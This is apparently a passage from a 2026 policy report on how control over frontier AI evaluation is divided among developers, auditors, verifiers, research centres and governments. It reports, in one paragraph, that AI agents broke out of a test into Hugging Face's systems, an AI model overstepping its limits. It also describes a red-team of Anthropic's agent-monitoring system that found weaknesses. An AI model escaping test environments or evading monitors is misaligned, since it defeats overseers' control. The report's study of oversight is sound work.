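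Expertise doesn't guarantee a sound test. Specialist mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, but in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. By June, people had checked the flagged problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that they corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Every earlier score on the full benchmark, whether from OpenAI or Epoch, had depended partly on faulty problems. Epoch's freedom to publish let it admit the errors but hadn't prevented them.

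Poor access can weaken an investigation as much as poor skills. In July and August 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Few people outside the AI companies are better qualified for such work, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

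Independence can't replace skill or access, as the objection says, but that doesn't mean developers should test themselves. An inexpert evaluator's mistakes go in both directions, and a second evaluator can catch some of them. If two of the weak evaluators test a model separately and both pass it, confidence rises to 86%, higher than it is after a pass selected by the developer. This works only if their mistakes are unrelated, so two agencies with the same software and staff training would gain less. Selection by a developer always biases the published result in the same direction, and running more tests increases that bias.

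Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, ask for both independence and deep expertise, and suggest that several organisations work together when none has all the necessary skills. They grade audits on a four-level scale by how much the auditor has to take the company's word for. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they judge that the top two levels aren't yet feasible and put the best current practice at the lowest. A government that announces a pass today therefore can't honestly claim to have ruled out such deception, however independent its testers are.

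Evaluators can avoid some confident errors by refusing to choose between a pass and a fail. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a proper finding, with a list of what the evaluator couldn't see. This also removes a developer's reason to restrict access. If the only possible verdicts are "found a danger" and "found no danger", a developer improves its chances of passing by showing the evaluator less, but that won't earn it a pass if the evaluator can publish that it couldn't tell, and why.

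## Ways of dividing control between several parties

An evaluator can publish a finding of "insufficient evidence" only if the developer doesn't control publication. Companies, lawmakers and researchers have proposed ways to divide that power and the other six points of control between several parties. Most of the proposals date from 2026, and few have gone beyond a pilot.

### Auditors the company hires

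On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, xAI's parent, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It says each company should have four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the clause on auditors, who are to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's monitoring works as designed without testing what the model can do.

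The government sets no method for these audits. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* finds that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no standard of independence and no duty to publish, and gives the government no role in selecting or approving auditors. The company chooses and pays the auditor. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

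The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the president's AI task force. They agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their minimum internal standards are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the auditor may start work before the company has written the standards to be checked. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

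In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investments in the United States points to the words "believe" and "should" in the pact. The official writes that a government lawyer would strike both from a security agreement because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise worded that way. The December commitments are firmer, since outsiders can at least ask each company in January who its auditor is. But the companies say only that they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance.

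Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how such an audit could mislead. A firm agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for approval of the whole system. The same firm may also have helped design the controls it is checking. The omissions Desai points to are real, but she runs a company that sells this kind of audit, so her call for accredited professionals is partly a sales pitch.

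The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Shared standards could help auditors compare the companies, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this coordination may raise antitrust concerns. Private plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development.

### An auditor of auditors

Eight months before the Accord, Brundage and colleagues had proposed a much fuller version of the same idea. Private auditors would choose their own methods and decide what counts as failure. A standard contract would set out their access, so that a developer couldn't give the most lenient auditor the best terms. The developer would promise not to look at, keep or train on the test questions without the auditor's consent. If the developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the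 refusal against it, a practice borrowed from financial auditing.

A non-profit would oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. It would write auditing standards, subject to final approval by the government, and accredit auditors. It could also revoke their accreditation. It might check their work by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Several governments could appoint members of its board so that no single government controlled it, and many of the members would come from outside both AI and auditing.

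This would fill the gap that Desai describes, and it comes closest to having government set the method and private firms apply it. But the oversight body doesn't exist, and creating one with real powers would take legislation. The developer would also keep some control over publication. Its board would get the full report, while the public might get only a summary written by the company and confirmed as fair by the auditor.

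The proposal is least developed on payment. It rules out fees that depend on the findings, but an auditor may still be lenient to win next year's contract. Other industries treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. A firm that audited only the Accord's six signatories, for equal fees, would get almost 17% of its fees from each, so it would need other customers to stay under either limit. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher limit.

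### Verifiers that a state approves

Some American states have started to regulate auditors without waiting for Congress. Their laws often use the term "independent verification organization" (IVO) for a licensed body of experts that judges whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues compare the laws and bills.

California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, has a state agency designate IVOs but doesn't oblige any developer to use one. Illinois's July law requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but the law doesn't name anyone to approve auditors. Connecticut is setting up a pilot with up to five approved IVOs, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also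 to look for a lenient verifier.

The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July, would have the Commerce Department license the verifiers and would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months. Under a bill in Ohio, by contrast, each verifier would choose which risks to assess.

Kalkar and colleagues warn that lawmakers are acting before anyone has worked out how IVOs should operate, which could lead to regulatory capture, where an industry comes to steer the people who oversee it. A developer can influence verifiers even without bribes or fees, by shaping what they look for. Anthropic has floated a draft bill in Congress under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. An honest verifier working to that standard could go without examining a tool that wrongly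 rejects job applicants. Anthropic is also helping to build the industry that will evaluate it, by creating an evaluation practice with the consultancy Accenture.

There is a good case for starting with catastrophes, since nobody can undo them. Kalkar and her co-authors belong to a foundation for independent evaluation, which would presumably gain from a wider market, but their argument about who sets the agenda doesn't depend on their motives. The civil rights groups that commented on CAISI's draft guidance made a similar argument.

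One proposed remedy divides control among several parties. Lawmakers decide which kinds of system need checking. Before testing, the verifier writes down its question, the model version, its methods and the evidence it needs. A public body that licenses verifiers decides whether the request for access is proportionate, and an arbitrator with binding powers settles disputes. If the company contests a technical finding, a panel of other verifiers reviews it. The company and the licensing body see the full report, and the public gets a statement of the result and its limits. Nobody has tried the whole design, which would require several new institutions.

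### Research centres for the classified test

The Federation of American Scientists objects that one official both sets and applies the standard for the NSA's secret hacking test. Most private auditors couldn't see the test, so the Federation wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These institutes work mainly for government agencies under long-term agreements. The Federation suggests MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money.

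The Federation models its proposal on FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services. Under FedRAMP, an outside assessor examines the product and officials make the final decision. For AI, a research centre would act as the assessor between the developer and the NSA, while the government would keep control of the threshold and the final decision. The Federation accepts that this would add time and cost, but thinks both are manageable because the centres already hold Pentagon contracts.

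A second team could catch the kind of mistake that CAISI found in its scoring of CVE-Bench and the British institute found in Zero Energy's router, but it would help less against political pressure. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors these centres, so a centre that embarrasses the NSA may worry about its next contract, much as a private auditor worries about losing its client. The Federation counts the centres' working relationships with the agencies as an advantage. These relationships do help with speed and security, but they weaken the centres' independence from the government unless an assessor that disagrees with the NSA can take its objection elsewhere, such as to a congressional committee with the right clearances.

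### Evaluators inside the company

Outside tests of a finished model can't show how a company uses its own AI systems day to day, and some of 2026's worst incidents began with that internal use. Charnock and colleagues argue for embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work in a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. METR carried out the first in March 2026. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research carried out the second, the six-day investigation at OpenAI. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host more evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive committed to a permanent arrangement.

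"Employee-like access" could mean many things. Charnock and colleagues break it into seven questions.

| Question | Possible answers | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What may evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents, limits on what those agents can do, whether models behave as intended | All three at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All of these, on a par with employees who do similar work |
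| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, continuously | Continuously |
| When does an assessment happen? | When the developer likes, at intervals, after certain events, unannounced | Continuous work, plus an investigation after any serious incident |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree them all beforehand |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
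| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, a government | A senior employee, then the board; eventually a government if the company's own bodies fail to act |

Control over publication matters most for outsiders. The developer could black out sensitive passages, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether the missing material affects the conclusions. Neither of the chief executives' published commitments guarantees all of this, and Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings have already begun.

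Embedding widens access the most. It also keeps secrets on the developer's premises, so the developer can show evaluators things it would never send to another organisation's servers. Its weakness is that the developer can end the arrangement. Charnock and colleagues cite on-site inspections in nuclear power, banking and meat production as precedents, but inspectors in those industries have legal authority. An evaluator who works among a company's staff for years may also come to share their view of what is normal. Kalkar and colleagues see embedding itself as an early sign of capture, because it makes evaluation on the company's terms seem routine.

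Better access doesn't give an evaluator the authority to stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and that nothing connects them. They note that banking supervision also began as an agreement among banks and became binding later. Embedded assessment might develop in the same way, but until it becomes binding, a company that doesn't like the results can leave.

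### Who pays

Whoever pays the evaluator can put pressure on all seven points of control. Philanthropists and developers now fund most private evaluation of frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues listed several alternatives: a pool run by a regulator, a levy on the whole industry, payment by insurers, and payment by businesses that use AI in risky settings. They didn't choose one but wanted progress by the end of 2026. Under the Accord, the companies still pay for evaluation.

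A levy could be small. If developers with combined revenues of $100 billion paid 0.1%, the fund would have $100 million a year, more than the British institute's budget. Much would depend on who ran the fund. An industry association might favour its members, while a ministry might reward evaluators whose findings suit it, as it could with an agency's budget.

Insurers have a direct interest in accurate audit results because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues consider this a good reason to let them pay for audits. But an insurer that covers damage up to $1 billion loses the same amount whether the damage comes to $1 billion or $100 billion. It would want careful audits of common failures but have less reason to pay for a search for rare disasters, which governments worry about most.

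Pooling the money isn't enough if the developer still picks the examiner. Gujarat combined its central fund with random assignment. Kalkar and colleagues partly address this problem by having the fund's administrator choose the panel that reviews a disputed finding and pay it from a protected reserve, so that a developer can't buy a more favorable second opinion.

### Governments testing together

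Several governments can also share a test. The International Network has published three joint exercises. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, answering from a supplied text, and performance in several languages. The second, in 2025, tested how well models' safeguards work in languages other than English. The third, later that year, tested AI agents, including how they handle fraud and hacking tasks.

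If two institutes run the same tasks on the same version of a model and get clearly different scores, the difference must come from the testing. One may have allowed more attempts, worded the instructions differently or used a faulty copy of the model. GLM-5.2, for example, received two different scores on ExploitBench. Testing in several languages adds another possible cause, because an AI model that marks the answers may be a worse judge in Kiswahili than in English. One agency working alone would probably never notice such effects.

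That, however, requires more than one institute to run the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each of the Network's ten members did in the three exercises. It distinguishes design authority, which means deciding what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computers, data, money and access to models that the test needs. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models.

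Kenya, the only African member, first annotated data and later designed tasks. In the exercise on agents, its researchers wrote tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated material into Kiswahili and helped with the hacking analysis. They are named as co-authors of the report. But Singapore and the UK led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. They contrast Kenya with the EU's AI Office, which ran tests that others had designed.

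The same study covers 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Teams that designed their own test but didn't control the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. Someone else could end their work by withdrawing computing credits or access.

Adan and colleagues relied on published documents, so Kenya may have run models without anyone recording it. Dividing the work by skill is also sensible, since Kenyans are better placed than Londoners to write a convincing example of Kenyan fraud. But if only two institutes ran the models, a report with ten governments' names on it provides at most two confirmations of the result.

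Joint publication makes it harder for one government to suppress a finding, although a reluctant member could delay the report if every member has to approve it. Joint testing does not improve access to unreleased models. In September, for example, the US government asked American companies to withhold theirs from the British.

### Shopping, delay, leaks and too few experts

When there are several evaluators, a developer can shop for a lenient one. Suppose a state approves five verifiers, and each has a 20% chance of passing a particular unsafe model. If the developer can quietly approach all five before hiring one, it has a 67% chance of finding one that would pass the model (1 − 0.8⁵). If the state assigns a verifier at random, the chance stays at 20%. Standard contracts make shopping harder but don't prevent it, because the differences may lie in the auditors' judgment. Random assignment,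 or a public record of every firm a developer has approached, would do more to prevent it.

Extra steps also take time. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A developer could release several models between two of the FRONTIER AI Act's half-yearly assessments. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit state which model version and safeguards it covers, and that it lapse when these change significantly. This would prevent readers from mistaking an old pass for a current one, but many models might spend much of their time on the market without a valid audit. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long they spend building and checking each system, with separate figures for each, which would at least show whether the checking is falling behind.

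Each additional organisation that holds a secret makes a leak more likely. If six organisations each have a 5% chance of a leak in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 26%. But organisations can share control without sharing every secret. One team can hold the test questions while another examines the model's code on the company's premises, and neither needs access to the other's material.

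An audit costs a developer little compared with training a frontier model, but a lawsuit from a developer unhappy with its result could ruin a small auditor. Brundage and colleagues fear that the threat of lawsuits will lead auditors to turn down the riskiest systems, and suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. The draft Great American AI Act would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. If such protection is too broad, nobody may be liable when a careless audit lets a dangerous model through.

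Staff are harder to find than money. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, including those in government institutes. METR had between 21 and 50 employees. If each of the Accord's six signatories hosted five evaluators for each of the three areas that Charnock and colleagues recommend, the work would take 90 people. A state's verifiers, an oversight body and a review panel would also need staff, and all these groups would compete for many of the same people.

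The government may also reject some of the available experts. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that administration officials distrusted the best-qualified groups because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, who already have many of the technical skills. They also suggest giving people who recently left AI companies narrow roles under a more independent lead auditor. Both would take time, but the Accord's auditors are due within weeks.

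All the arrangements take at least some of the testing away from the developer. But in the two that the leading companies have promised to carry out, the Accord and embedded evaluators, the company still decides how bad a result must be before it changes its plans. The table shows who would have the main say at each point.

| | White House Accord | Auditing proposal | Verifiers, as Kalkar and colleagues design them | Research centres | Embedded evaluators | Joint government tests |
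|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | Company | Oversight body and auditor | Lawmakers, then verifier | Government | Company and evaluator | Lead institutes |
| Who holds the tasks | Not specified | Auditor | Verifier | Government | Evaluator | Several institutes |
| Access | Company | Standard contract | Licensing body and arbitrator | Developer | Company | Developer, unless the model is open |
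| Running the test | Auditor | Auditor | Verifier | Research centre | Evaluator | Lead institutes |
| Verdict | Auditor | Auditor | Verifier, or panel if disputed | Government | Evaluator | Lead institutes |
| Threshold | Company | Oversight body and auditor | Lawmakers | Government | Company | None |
| Publication | Company | Company, with auditor's attestation | Verifier | Government | Evaluator, after redactions | Participants together |
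| Who pays | Company | Not settled | Pooled fund | Taxpayers | Not settled | Taxpayers |
| Tried with AI? | Hiring due by 31 December 2026 | Only in weaker forms | No | No | Two short pilots | Three times |
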